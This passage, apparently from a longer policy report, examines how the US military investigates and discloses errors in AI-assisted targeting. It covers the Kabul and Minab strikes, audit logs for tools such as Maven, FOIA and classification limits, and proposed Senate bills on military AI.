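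A command investigation is more formal than an assessment and is used for complicated cases or possible misconduct. A commander can order one after an assessment or instead of one. If credible information points to a crime, the assessment stops and criminal investigators take over.

If the findings are critical, the commander may take no action, reprimand someone, remove an officer from a job or start proceedings that can end in a court martial. Commanders also decide whether to acknowledge the death, offer a condolence payment or pay for medical care, and they can do so before the assessment is finished. The brother has no enforceable right to any of this.

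### Who chooses the investigator

The instruction bars anyone directly involved in a strike from reviewing or assessing it. But the command chooses who does the review or assessment, and the commander or a delegate approves the result, returns it with guidance or reassigns the work to another unit. Army rules also generally call for an investigating officer who outranks the people under investigation.

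A colonel from another unit can probably judge a drone crew fairly under this arrangement. It works much less well when the mistake began with senior commanders, because an officer who asks why a headquarters approved 1,000 targets in a day may be judging the general who has to approve the report. The commander can ask a separate command to take over the investigation, but the instruction doesn't require it.

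Keeping most reviews inside the command makes sense because its staff already have access to the secret video, know the operation and can change their methods the next day. An inspector general is more independent but still needs cooperation. When the DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the Pentagon's civilian harm programme, policy officials refused to let the evaluators watch the programme's steering committee meet or use the tool that tracked its progress.

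### The Kabul strike

The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 went through most of these stages. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. Believing a white Toyota was part of another plot, a drone crew followed it for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it, though the driver was the aid worker with the water jugs.

Central Command announced that it had removed an imminent threat and cited secondary explosions as a sign that the car held explosives. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer for the families, testified to a Senate committee that officials maintained for 19 days that the strike was "righteous" and "successful" (*Statement of Hina Shamsi*, 2022).

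On 10 September The New York Times published a reconstruction of the strike. Its reporters had interviewed the driver's relatives and colleagues and obtained security-camera footage of him filling containers with water at his office. They found no sign of a second explosion. A week later the head of Central Command admitted that the strike was a mistake. The military had already opened its own inquiry and might have reached the same conclusion without the newspaper, though perhaps later.

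The Pentagon then asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who was outside the chain of command for the strike, to conduct a further review. He reported in November that nobody had broken the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, in which people read new evidence as support for what they already believe. The drone video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. Just Security notes that the full report stayed classified.

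In December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody. The Pentagon had offered the families condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan, but Shamsi testified in February 2022 that they were still waiting to leave.

Part of Central Command's investigation became public in 2023, after The New York Times sued for it. Outsiders learned from it that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and had concluded within about three hours that at least three children were dead.

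Said could rewatch the video and interview the people who had misread it. If a vision model misreads video, an investigator can't interview it in the same way and has to rely on whatever the software or its users saved.

### How Israel's procedure differs

Israel separates the first inquiry from the commanders involved more clearly than the United States does. Since 2014, a standing body in the General Staff, the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, has examined serious incidents using officers from outside the chain of command involved in the incident. It sends its findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The Advocate General's department also advises on the law of targeting, so the decision may involve judging the department's own advice.

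The mechanism can work quickly. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers in a World Central Kitchen convoy, which Just Security describes as visibly marked. Within days the military published findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. It said the drone crew believed there was a gunman in the convoy and could not see the charity's markings at night. By comparison, the United States took more than three months to decide that it would punish nobody for the Kabul strike. However, the victims in Gaza included citizens of several friendly countries whose governments demanded answers, so the case is weak evidence of how the mechanism treats strikes that kill only Palestinians.

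### The civilian harm programme and its cuts

In January 2022 Austin ordered a plan to fix the weaknesses that the Kabul strike and earlier cases had exposed. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, released that August, created the assessment cells, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and expertise, and red teams, whose members argue against a proposed target before anyone attacks it. Said had recommended a similar check to counter confirmation bias. The Army reopened a school for red teams in 2023.

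The plan called for 166 new posts, and the Pentagon had filled nearly all of them by late 2024, according to a Stimson Center review (2024). It also called for a shared database of harm reports, investigations and lessons, due in October 2025. The inspector general judged in February 2025 that most of the plan's 11 objectives were largely complete. But the steering committee had taken until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each task, and an official admitted that the tracking data were incomplete and inaccurate.

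The cuts began that month. *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* (Ismay and Khan) reported in March that staff at the policy office and the Center had been told both would close. Senior commanders had all rejected the cuts in a poll described in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026). The poll's three options were to cut the staff by 65 percent, keep one small central office, or abolish the programme (Rose, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, WJCT, 2026).

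The Center still exists because federal law requires it, but the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) shows that its staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. The Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, quotes officials who say the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

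Much of the system still exists in policy and law. The 2023 instruction remained in force when the inspector general reported in May 2026, and the law still requires a policy with uniform standards for recording and investigating harm. The Pentagon's policy chief argued that the department complied with the law on the Center because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the Center specific tasks, and that the department had not explained how nine people without the database would do them. The inspector general seems right, because having full-time staff doesn't show that the Center can do those tasks. By August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration.

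Some investigations still take place. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the official count for 2025, which excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The Department of War counts only deaths from weapons that American forces operated. If an ally bombed a building identified as a target using American software, the count would exclude the victims.

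In May 2026 the top commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). That seems inconsistent with the instruction, because the first step is to compare a report with the command's own strike records, which requires neither a visit to Iran nor the cancelled database. The comparison does require staff, and Central Command's civilian harm team had only one person left.

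The shortage may also change what counts as an investigation. A study for the Center suggested that in a large war, commands may have to assess harm across a whole campaign instead of strike by strike. That might produce a reasonable estimate of how many people died, but it wouldn't show why a particular analyst mistook a flour store for a rocket store.

### What an investigator would need from the software

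An investigator reconstructing an AI-assisted decision needs an audit trail, which is a stored record of what the system showed, what people did with it and when. If any of these is missing, the record leaves that part of the decision unclear.

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Input data and their dates | Whether the finding rested on an old image or database entry |
| Model version and settings | Which model made the error, and whether others have since repeated it |
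| Output as displayed | What the officer saw, including any warning |
| Confidence score | Whether staff ignored a low score or trusted a misleadingly high one |
| Evidence opened | Whether the analyst looked at the image and reports or only at a summary |
| Time spent | Whether the analyst had time to read the evidence |
| Edits and rejected alerts | Who changed the building's description or dismissed a sign of civilians |
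| Approver | Who accepted the target, and which version of the folder that person saw |

The output as it appeared on screen is probably the hardest record to recover. The same search run a month after the strike may give a different result, because somebody has corrected the database or the supplier has updated the model. A language model can also answer the same question in different words each time. If an officer says there was no warning, an engineer says there was one, and nobody saved the screen, the investigator can't tell who is right, even though both may be sincere. The Minab accounts conflict on much the same point.

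A record that reads "Maven recommended it" doesn't identify which AI model was involved. Claude was already connected to the system, and according to Just Security, the Pentagon said in a sworn statement in June 2026 that a government version of xAI's Grok had also contributed to Maven workflows. Those workflows supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran. If a summary in a target folder left out a bakery's delivery contract, the investigator would need to know which model wrote the summary before checking whether the same model had left similar evidence out of other folders.

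Investigators need to know which settings an officer used for a check. In the Palantir tool that searches for schools and hospitals near a target, one officer might search within 50 metres of the building and another within 500, and a folder that records only "check completed" would not show which. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that users of a related tool can confirm or reject the software's detections of civilians. If an officer rejected a detection of people inside the warehouse, that decision could be the most important fact in the inquiry.

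A log can show how long a target folder was open on an analyst's screen, but not whether the analyst was reading it. The analyst may also have discussed the folder with a colleague across the room. The time is more useful when compared with those of other analysts on the shift. If one analyst spent 70 seconds on a warehouse while the others averaged 15 minutes, that analyst should explain the difference. If everyone averaged 70 seconds, investigators should question whoever set the workload, so a good log can also protect junior staff from unfair blame.

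### What the rules and systems are known to keep

The 2023 instruction requires commands to keep at least the following data about an incident: the date, place and type of operation, the weapon and target, the units involved, the estimated casualties, the lessons and any action the commander ordered. It doesn't mention the software, its output or the time anyone spent on review. The older targeting manual fills part of this gap, since each target graphic shows who its analysts were and when its evidence dates from.

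Palantir's public documentation for its commercial products describes audit logs of what users do, and the government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts. Neither shows whether Maven saves what an officer saw on screen, or for how long. The instruction sets no retention period of its own and refers commands to the Pentagon's general records rules. Those rules protect a finished investigation report more clearly than a temporary display. This year's bills in Congress would require more record keeping, but they too give little guidance on which details to save.

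Rules alone may not ensure adequate records. People were already required to complete Central Command's files on civilian casualties, but in 2021 the inspector general found that the files were inconsistent and possibly incomplete, so the command could not show that its subordinates had followed policy.

The software may also change while an inquiry is under way. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a 2026 opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that civilian deaths do not automatically suspend the tools involved. Even without a suspension, saving a copy of the model, settings and data on the day of the incident would preserve the evidence while troops keep using the system.

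### Storage, secrecy and staff time

Storage limits are a weak reason not to log decisions, but a stronger reason not to keep all the video. If the software saved 20 megabytes for each nomination, enough for several screen images and the text behind them, 5,000 nominations a day would take up about 37 terabytes a year. Two large hard drives could hold that. A hundred drone feeds at five megabits a second would produce about 2,000 terabytes a year. These figures are illustrative. A command could keep only the clips its analysts used, but it would then lose footage that nobody had flagged, such as an hour showing bakery vans at the door. A sensible compromise is to keep all recent footage of any place the force has attacked.

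The records also need to last for years. According to the Center's annual report, Africa Command has worked on procedures for investigating events more than five years old. If a system erased its logs after 90 days, investigators of such an event would not have them.

Security is a more serious concern, because a complete log would put targets, intelligence sources and the habits of individual analysts in one place, where a spy could learn a lot from them. But much of this information is already on classified networks, and an investigator can use it without publishing it. Restricting access and encrypting the files would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

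The burden of record-keeping depends on how much staff have to type. Software can record clicks, times and screens automatically. If analysts also had to spend two minutes explaining each decision, 1,000 nominations a day would take 33 hours of work, or nearly three people on 12-hour shifts. At 5,000 a day, it would take 14 people, most of a 20-person cell. Requiring a written reason only when someone overrides a warning or rejects a sign of civilians would take far less time and cover the decisions an investigator is most likely to ask about.

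Staff who know the system monitors them might also open every document without reading it, or avoid recording doubts that could later be used against them. Under the instruction, findings about individuals' accountability are removed before commands share the lessons of an investigation, which deals with part of this problem. Investigators could still test whether people were reading by asking a few analysts, soon after a shift, what was in a document they had opened.

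The command that carried out the strike shouldn't hold the only copy of the log. If the system automatically sent a second copy to an inspector general, the commander under investigation could not decide which entries the investigator received.

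## Why officials often leave questions unanswered

Even if a command keeps a complete log of a mistaken strike, the public sees it only if officials release it. In 2026 American officials said a lot about how quickly AI helps them strike, but very little about how often the AI is wrong or how closely people check it. Officials have good legal grounds for some of this silence. In other cases they have given no reason, and outsiders have had to guess.

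### Questions about Maven

The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment when AFP asked in April how Maven was performing in the war with Iran, and Pigman reports no explanation from either. In March, according to Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what role, if any, AI had played in choosing targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations.

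A Pentagon official told NBC News that the department would reply directly to the lawmakers who had written, as it does with all letters from Congress. The lawmakers may therefore have received answers that the public hasn't seen.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, none of them a defence official: two from human rights groups, two from research institutes and one from a university. None of the seven documents added to the record came from a defence ministry; they include a Red Cross submission and the +972 Magazine article on Lavender. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported the witnesses' warning that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

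The Pentagon's absence may not mean much. The notice doesn't show whether the commission invited anyone from the department, and the commission has no power to write legislation, so officials have less reason to attend. Two senior Pentagon technology officials, Cameron Stanley and Emil Michael, did testify about AI to a House subcommittee earlier in the year.

### The Minab report

The school in Minab is a clearer case, because lawmakers repeatedly asked for the same document. Reuters reported on 5 March, five days after the strike, that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. Later that month, 46 senators asked for a swift investigation and public findings. The Pentagon told News From The States only that the "incident is under investigation".

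The general leading the inquiry submitted a first version to Central Command in April. On 19 May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the inquiry was "coming to the end" and that transparency was important, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *US again avoids taking responsibility for Iran school attack* (2026) reports that he promised to share the results once the inquiry was complete. Cooper said the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, although satellite images show that the building had stood behind its own wall for about ten years.

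In June, senators drafted a defence bill that would hold back much of Hegseth's travel budget until he submitted several overdue reports, including this one, according to WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On 13 July about two dozen Democratic senators gave Hegseth and Cooper a week to act. In their letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, they asked for the unredacted report, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent similar mistakes and a briefing. They wrote that, if the reported death toll was right, the strike was the US military's worst civilian casualty incident since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991, killing more than 400 people.

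*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's answer that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates. In August, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that Congress still had no accounting of the strike (Senator Reed's office, *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*). By mid-October, outlets including Common Dreams (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026) were reporting that the Pentagon planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since the elections.

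The military took 19 days to admit its mistake after the Kabul strike in 2021, but it has made no formal admission in the more than nine months since Minab. The comparison is a little unfair, because American forces had left Afghanistan by the time of the Kabul admission, whereas Central Command was still running a war when it received the Minab report.

Cohen reported in July that the military had also held off on a routine review of the Minab strike. Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages. Within a week, the military completed the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Nobody had ordered the third by early July. In that stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), go through all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence.

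A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at once. The official attributed the delay since April to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. One of Cohen's anonymous sources disagreed, saying both reviews could have run together and the Pentagon was "in damage control". By this account, senior leaders remembered a third-stage DIA analysis in 2025 that contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job.

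The official's explanation for the delay is believable, since the analyst's unheeded note about the school dates from 2019. But it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not confirm in the meantime whose missile hit the building. The secrecy may also have hurt the military itself. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders still choosing targets could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

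### Who can demand an answer

No American law requires a press officer to answer a reporter. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives people a right to existing federal records, subject to nine exemptions, and they can sue if an agency refuses. It does not require an agency to answer questions or create records. A request for Maven's review-time logs from 28 February is therefore better than one asking how long people spent checking each target, provided that Maven kept such logs.

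Congress is in a stronger position than the public. Agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, and lawmakers can read classified reports in secure rooms. But a letter from a group of members has no legal force. The Justice Department took the view in 2017 that individual members cannot conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee has authorised them to. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees.

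All the senators who signed the July letter were Democrats, and Republicans held the Senate. This helps explain why several senators also asked Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, to open a bipartisan investigation ending in a report and a public hearing (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). Hegseth faced little consequence for missing the deadline because the senators who wrote to him, unlike Wicker's committee, could not compel testimony.

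### Classification and operational security

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the main American rules on classification. Authorised officials can classify information about subjects such as military operations, weapons or intelligence methods if they can describe how its release would damage national security. The first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records. Judges can review a decision to withhold records, but they usually defer to a plausible explanation from the government.

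The same order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce because one document can contain both a real secret and an embarrassing error. The Minab report, for example, could describe both how sharp American satellite images are and how many people missed a playground in one. FOIA requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the rest, so the Pentagon could black out the satellite's capabilities and publish the date of the picture.

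A 1953 Supreme Court case shows why people distrust blanket claims of secrecy. The Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The government argued that the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. When the report surfaced about half a century later, it described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the equipment. In 2005 an appeals court still refused to reopen the case, because details of the bomber itself could have been sensitive at the time of the crash.

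Officials also cite operational security, which means denying an enemy small facts that are useful in combination. The number of analysts on a shift may be harmless by itself, but combined with their hours and the size of their queue, it could show when a headquarters is overloaded. FOIA has no separate exemption for operational security, but officials can classify a compilation of harmless facts if the combination reveals something new. The security argument is sound for a headquarters that is fighting now, but it gets weaker as the staff, software and workload change.

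Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has any records. Americans call this a Glomar response, after the ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a Soviet submarine in the 1970s. The response is lawful when the existence of the records is secret, as it might be if someone asked for target folders on a country where American forces were operating covertly.

A Glomar response fails once officials have acknowledged the fact it refuses to confirm or deny. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because senior officials had publicly discussed the agency's interest in the strikes. The Pentagon would have similar trouble refusing to confirm that it has records of Maven's use in Iran, but it could still argue that another exemption covers their contents.

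### Open inquiries and lawsuits

The Pentagon has most consistently explained its silence about Minab by citing an open inquiry. Part of that argument is legally strong. FOIA lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could interfere with a case, and witnesses who read one another's accounts may adjust their own. In military law, a senior leader who declares someone guilty before a trial can give the defence grounds to challenge the case. Hegseth therefore has good reason not to say that a particular analyst was negligent, but the same concern hardly applies to disclosing how old a database entry was.

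FOIA's fifth exemption covers drafts and internal advice that precede a decision, so that officials can argue frankly. Facts in a draft can often still be released. A report that reached Central Command in April can remain a draft until the command approves its findings, and until then officials can truthfully say that "the investigation is ongoing." That is a weak explanation for a long delay, because the people who give it also control when it stops being true.

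Lawsuits can lead officials to disclose less or more. The fifth exemption also covers material that government lawyers prepare for a case, and lawyers often advise officials to say nothing that an opponent could use as an admission. But judges make the parties support their arguments with evidence. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's inability to monitor military use of Claude comes from the company's case against the Pentagon, and the clearest official statement about AI in the Iran campaign came from a different lawsuit.

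### Company secrets

FOIA does not apply to Palantir, which can decline to answer any question. When someone asks the Pentagon for Palantir's documents, FOIA's fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the company supplied. The Supreme Court broadened this protection in 2019, ruling that a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Officials who release trade secrets without legal authority can face prosecution.

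This exemption could reasonably cover Maven's source code or how Palantir calculates its prices. It is a weaker basis for withholding test results the government produced itself, because it applies to information obtained from someone outside the government. If the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency measured how often a vision model mistook civilian trucks for launchers, the agency would probably need a security reason to withhold the result.

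Palantir publicly denied any blame for the Minab error, but outsiders can't check the denial without records that the company and the Pentagon are free to withhold.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Officials may also leave a question unanswered because they don't know the answer. The Intercept (2026) reports that Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. That figure counts investigations, not incidents. An official quoted in the same article spoke of hundreds of possible cases in Iran and asked how Central Command's one remaining civilian harm specialist would get through them when the Yemen cases were still unfinished.

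A low official count of civilian harm can mean either that few strikes harmed civilians or that few people investigated. In April, senators asked Hegseth to explain by 4 May the cuts to civilian harm programmes, according to Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). The cuts could affect public disclosure as well as civilian safety, because a Freedom of Information Act request cannot obtain an assessment that nobody carried out.

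Missing software records can also leave questions unanswered. Just Security points out that operators may not know how the system generated a target nomination, so the officer in charge may honestly be unable to explain it later.

These cases differ from a refusal but can look the same from outside, so it helps when an agency says which one applies. If the Pentagon searched properly and replied that it had no records of review times, people would learn that nobody was measuring how long the checks took. They wouldn't learn this from a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist.

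### Elections and embarrassment

Officials may also leave questions unanswered to avoid political damage. This is not a legal ground for withholding information, and they rarely give it as a reason. The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, a June article on the possibility that the Minab findings would never be released, quotes a Democratic senator who thought that classifying them would be a way to avoid a public admission. As a member of the opposing party, the senator has an interest in making that claim.

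Publishing the preliminary finding would also have been awkward for officials, because they would have been contradicting the president. According to Stewart and Ali, Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us". In July he told Fox News that there could not be a conclusive report. He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame, but suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments at the school could be AI-generated.

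*Trump aides seek 'quiet' in Iran war but say attacks may intensify* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reports that senior aides wanted to keep the war from escalating before the midterms. This shows that the election affected White House thinking about the war, but not that it affected the report. The October accounts of a plan to wait until after the vote are more direct evidence that it did. But if the election had been the only obstacle, the Pentagon could have published the report in November. It apparently did not, which suggests that something else was also holding the report back, perhaps an unfinished review, a dispute over classification or continued reluctance to admit fault.

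### The rules in Britain and Israel

British law puts people who request information in a somewhat stronger position. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body must normally say whether it holds the information and, if so, supply it. The Ministry of Defence can refuse if disclosure would be likely to harm the country's defence or the effectiveness of its forces, but it must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. Someone who disagrees with a refusal can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

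Information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies or special forces is exempt from disclosure, regardless of the public interest in releasing it, and the ministry can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any. The ministry can also reject a request that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. For example, if records of how many minutes British analysts spend on each machine-generated finding are spread across thousands of separate target folders, the ministry could refuse a request for the figures because of the staff time alone, without arguing that they are sensitive.

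Israel's Freedom of Information Law of 1998 does not cover military intelligence or the main security services. Other public bodies must withhold information that might harm national security. A request about Lavender would therefore probably fail before anyone considered how much the public needed to know. Journalists must also submit reports on many security subjects to a military censor.

The Israeli military has said that human analysts make the final decision on targets. An analyst interviewed by Responsible Statecraft wants policymakers to press the military on what the review process "really" looks like for these operations. The military could disclose, without naming any targets, how many people usually review each one and what evidence they must open. This would be much more informative than repeating that a human decides.

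### What officials have disclosed

American officials have disclosed some information about AI targeting. Cooper confirmed that his forces were "leveraging a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran. Pigman describes a demonstration, posted online, in which a Pentagon official showed Maven "magically" turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Stanley told Congress that Maven had enabled 13,000 strikes. The Air Force published figures from its planning trials, including the share of machine-made plans that were usable.

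The most specific disclosure came in June 2026, when the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn statement that Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven. The officer made the statement in a lawsuit against xAI, the Elon Musk company that developed Grok.

A sworn declaration is better evidence than a remark at a press conference, because lying in a declaration is a crime. This one establishes that Grok had some part in the campaign, which the public demonstrations had not. Its total of 2,000 targets in 96 hours averages about 500 a day. If that total includes the more than 1,000 counted on the first day, American forces hit at most about 330 a day over the next three days.

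The phrase "contributed to workflows" could describe ranking targets, summarising intelligence or drafting a routine message. The statement, as Just Security reports it, doesn't show how often Grok was wrong, who reviewed its work or whether it had any connection with the school in Minab. The Pentagon named a supplier and counted the targets when that helped to show how useful the software was. It would be more convincing if it were as open about the checks on the software's output.

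### What needs to stay secret

The case for secrecy depends on what an enemy could do with a particular fact.

| Fact | What an enemy could do with it | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the force plans to strike | Move the equipment or people | Very strong until the strike |
| The sensor or intercept behind a finding | Avoid the camera or stop using the telephone | Strong, often for years |
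| Error rates by weather and terrain | Choose when to move and how to hide | Fairly strong |
| Share of approved targets that proved wrong across a past campaign | Very little, apart from propaganda | Weak |
| Average reviewers and minutes per target in a past campaign | Perhaps estimate how many decoys would overload a staff | Fairly weak |
| Date of the image used for the Minab strike | Very little, since the building is gone | Weak |

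Publishing detailed error rates can help an enemy. According to published figures, Maven's software recognised only 30 percent of tanks in snow, and an enemy who knows this has a good reason to move tanks when it snows. Such details are also the most useful for judging the software. Cleared inspectors could see the detailed results, while the public saw only the share of approved targets that later proved wrong.

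Officials could reply that publishing even the overall figure would help an enemy's propaganda, and that staff might record fewer of their errors if they expected them to be made public. The second objection is stronger, but a command could reduce the problem by publishing totals for a whole campaign, which wouldn't identify any analyst. Propaganda is a poor reason for secrecy in a case like Minab, where Iran has already shown the wreckage to the world.

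Officials have limited security reasons to withhold information about reviewers. Iran could count the explosions on its own territory, so it already had a rough idea of how many targets the United States attacked each day. Learning that two people had spent ten minutes reviewing each target would not have told it where the next missile would land. During a campaign, the figure might still encourage an enemy to flood the system with decoys, which is a reason to delay publishing it but not to withhold it permanently.

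### How much to infer from silence

Silence is evidence of bad results only if officials with good results would have been more likely to speak. As an invented example, suppose a command with a low error rate would publish it 30 percent of the time, and a command with a high one would do so 5 percent of the time. If someone initially thought the two equally likely, silence should raise their estimate of the chance of a high error rate from 50 percent to about 58 percent. Where secrecy is routine, one more refusal should change people's minds only slightly.

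The Pentagon's habit of publishing flattering figures makes its silence about Maven's errors a bit more suspicious. But that silence doesn't show that the software performs badly, much less that AI caused the strike on the school. The delayed report might even support Palantir's account and place nearly all the blame on old records and hurried commanders. The Pentagon's defenders also can't treat the lack of published failures as a sign that there were none.

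Some members of Congress may know much more than they can say, because classified briefings leave little public trace. On 2 November, eight months after the war began, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. If officials had already answered in secret, their answers had not become public.

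## Laws and rules proposed to require checks and disclosure

Lawmakers who get no answers from the Pentagon can try to require checks and records by law. Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and both chambers put AI provisions into their drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Most of the proposals would improve training, testing or record-keeping. They would do much less about how many targets a staff has to review in a day, and none appears to require officials to tell the public how often approved targets turn out to be wrong.

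### Seven requirements and a day of 1,000 nominations

The bills can be judged by applying them to the invented headquarters from the earlier examples, where 20 people review 1,000 target nominations in a day and 10 of the 50 wrong nominations get through. The table draws on Just Security's comparison of the bills, but the last column is an inference from who would hold the information.

| Requirement | Senate bill | Who would probably see the result |
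|---|---|---|
| A named accountable commander | Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | The chain of command and investigators |
| Extra human review of uncertain outputs | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | The headquarters |
| Operator training | Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly), among others | Units and their trainers |
| Error rates no worse than a trained person's | AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | The defense secretary |
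| Retained targeting records | Kelly's bill | Investigators |
| A repository of incidents | Schiff's bill | Pentagon officials |
| Reports to Congress | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed), among others | Members of Congress |

Schiff's bill would require the military to designate a commander who is accountable under military and international law for each engagement or "class of engagements". A headquarters with 1,000 target nominations could treat them all as one class and name one colonel. That would change little, because Army rules already make commanders responsible for what their staffs do. If ten commanders took 100 nominations each, they could review them at five minutes apiece in a little over eight hours, and would have a better chance of knowing what they had approved. Because the bill deals with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lawyers could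 argue about whether it applies to a target that Maven recommends and a pilot later bombs.

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require a person to further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. If the software marked 100 of the 1,000 nominations as uncertain and each got another 30 minutes of review, the extra work would take 50 hours, or about four people on 12-hour shifts. If those 100 included five of the ten errors that would otherwise have got through, and the reviewers caught four of them, six errors would get through instead of ten.

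That would be a good use of labour, but only if the software is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. An overconfident model would refer too few of its errors for review. The school in Minab might not have counted as uncertain, because the database entry for the building showed no uncertainty. The rule would help more if it treated a warning about old data as an anomaly that somebody had to resolve. The bill lets the Pentagon delay notifying Congress of some high-consequence AI capabilities if immediate disclosure could endanger national security, but this exception doesn't apply to the review.

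Every bill except Slotkin's would require operators to have some understanding of the AI they use. Kelly's adds specialised training in working with machines, and Schiff's would have operators assess whether an output complies with American and international law. If training halved the share of errors that reviewers miss, five wrong nominations would get through instead of ten, without lengthening the day's work. The evidence that training can do this is indirect, and the bills don't explain how a course should deal with automation bias. A separate bill from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, might produce better evidence by requiring the Pentagon to study where AI improves people's performance and where it makes them worse.

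Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The defense secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made errors no more often than a trained operator. This error-rate test applies only to the waiver, so it wouldn't cover target nominations that people review.

Congress could extend the test to decision support, but software that got 50 of 1,000 nominations wrong would then pass if trained analysts had the same error rate. It would still pass if it made 5,000 nominations a day and got 250 wrong. Proving that a system meets the standard also takes a lot of testing, because 20 errors in a trial of 400 targets are consistent with a true error rate of about 3 to 8 percent.

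Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records relating to targeting decisions. An investigator who later learned that one of the 1,000 nominated targets was a flour store would have records to examine, though perhaps only the final target folder. The requirement would not change the nominations at the time they were made.

An incident repository like the one in Schiff's bill would be most useful if it included mistakes that reviewers caught. On the invented day, reviewers catch 40 errors and miss ten, which look like successes until someone finds the error. Logging the 40 at five minutes each would take a little over three hours a day, and after a month the staff would have about 1,200 examples of how its nominations go wrong. Just Security notes that few of the bills specifically call for reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on the software, the incidents that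 matter most here.

Proposals from Schiff, Gillibrand, and Coons and Reed would all require the Pentagon to report to Congress in some form. A committee could learn little from a report of 1,200 errors in a month unless the report also gave the number of nominations, in this case 30,000. Coons and Reed would exempt some weapons from legal and other reviews if people supervised them continuously and the defense secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress of the intended use, and Congress could object.

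### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Any of these ideas would most likely become law through the NDAA. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill's AI language largely follows Coons and Reed's proposal and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted that language into the committee's base text. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, so it evidently doesn't see the rules as a reason to use less of it.

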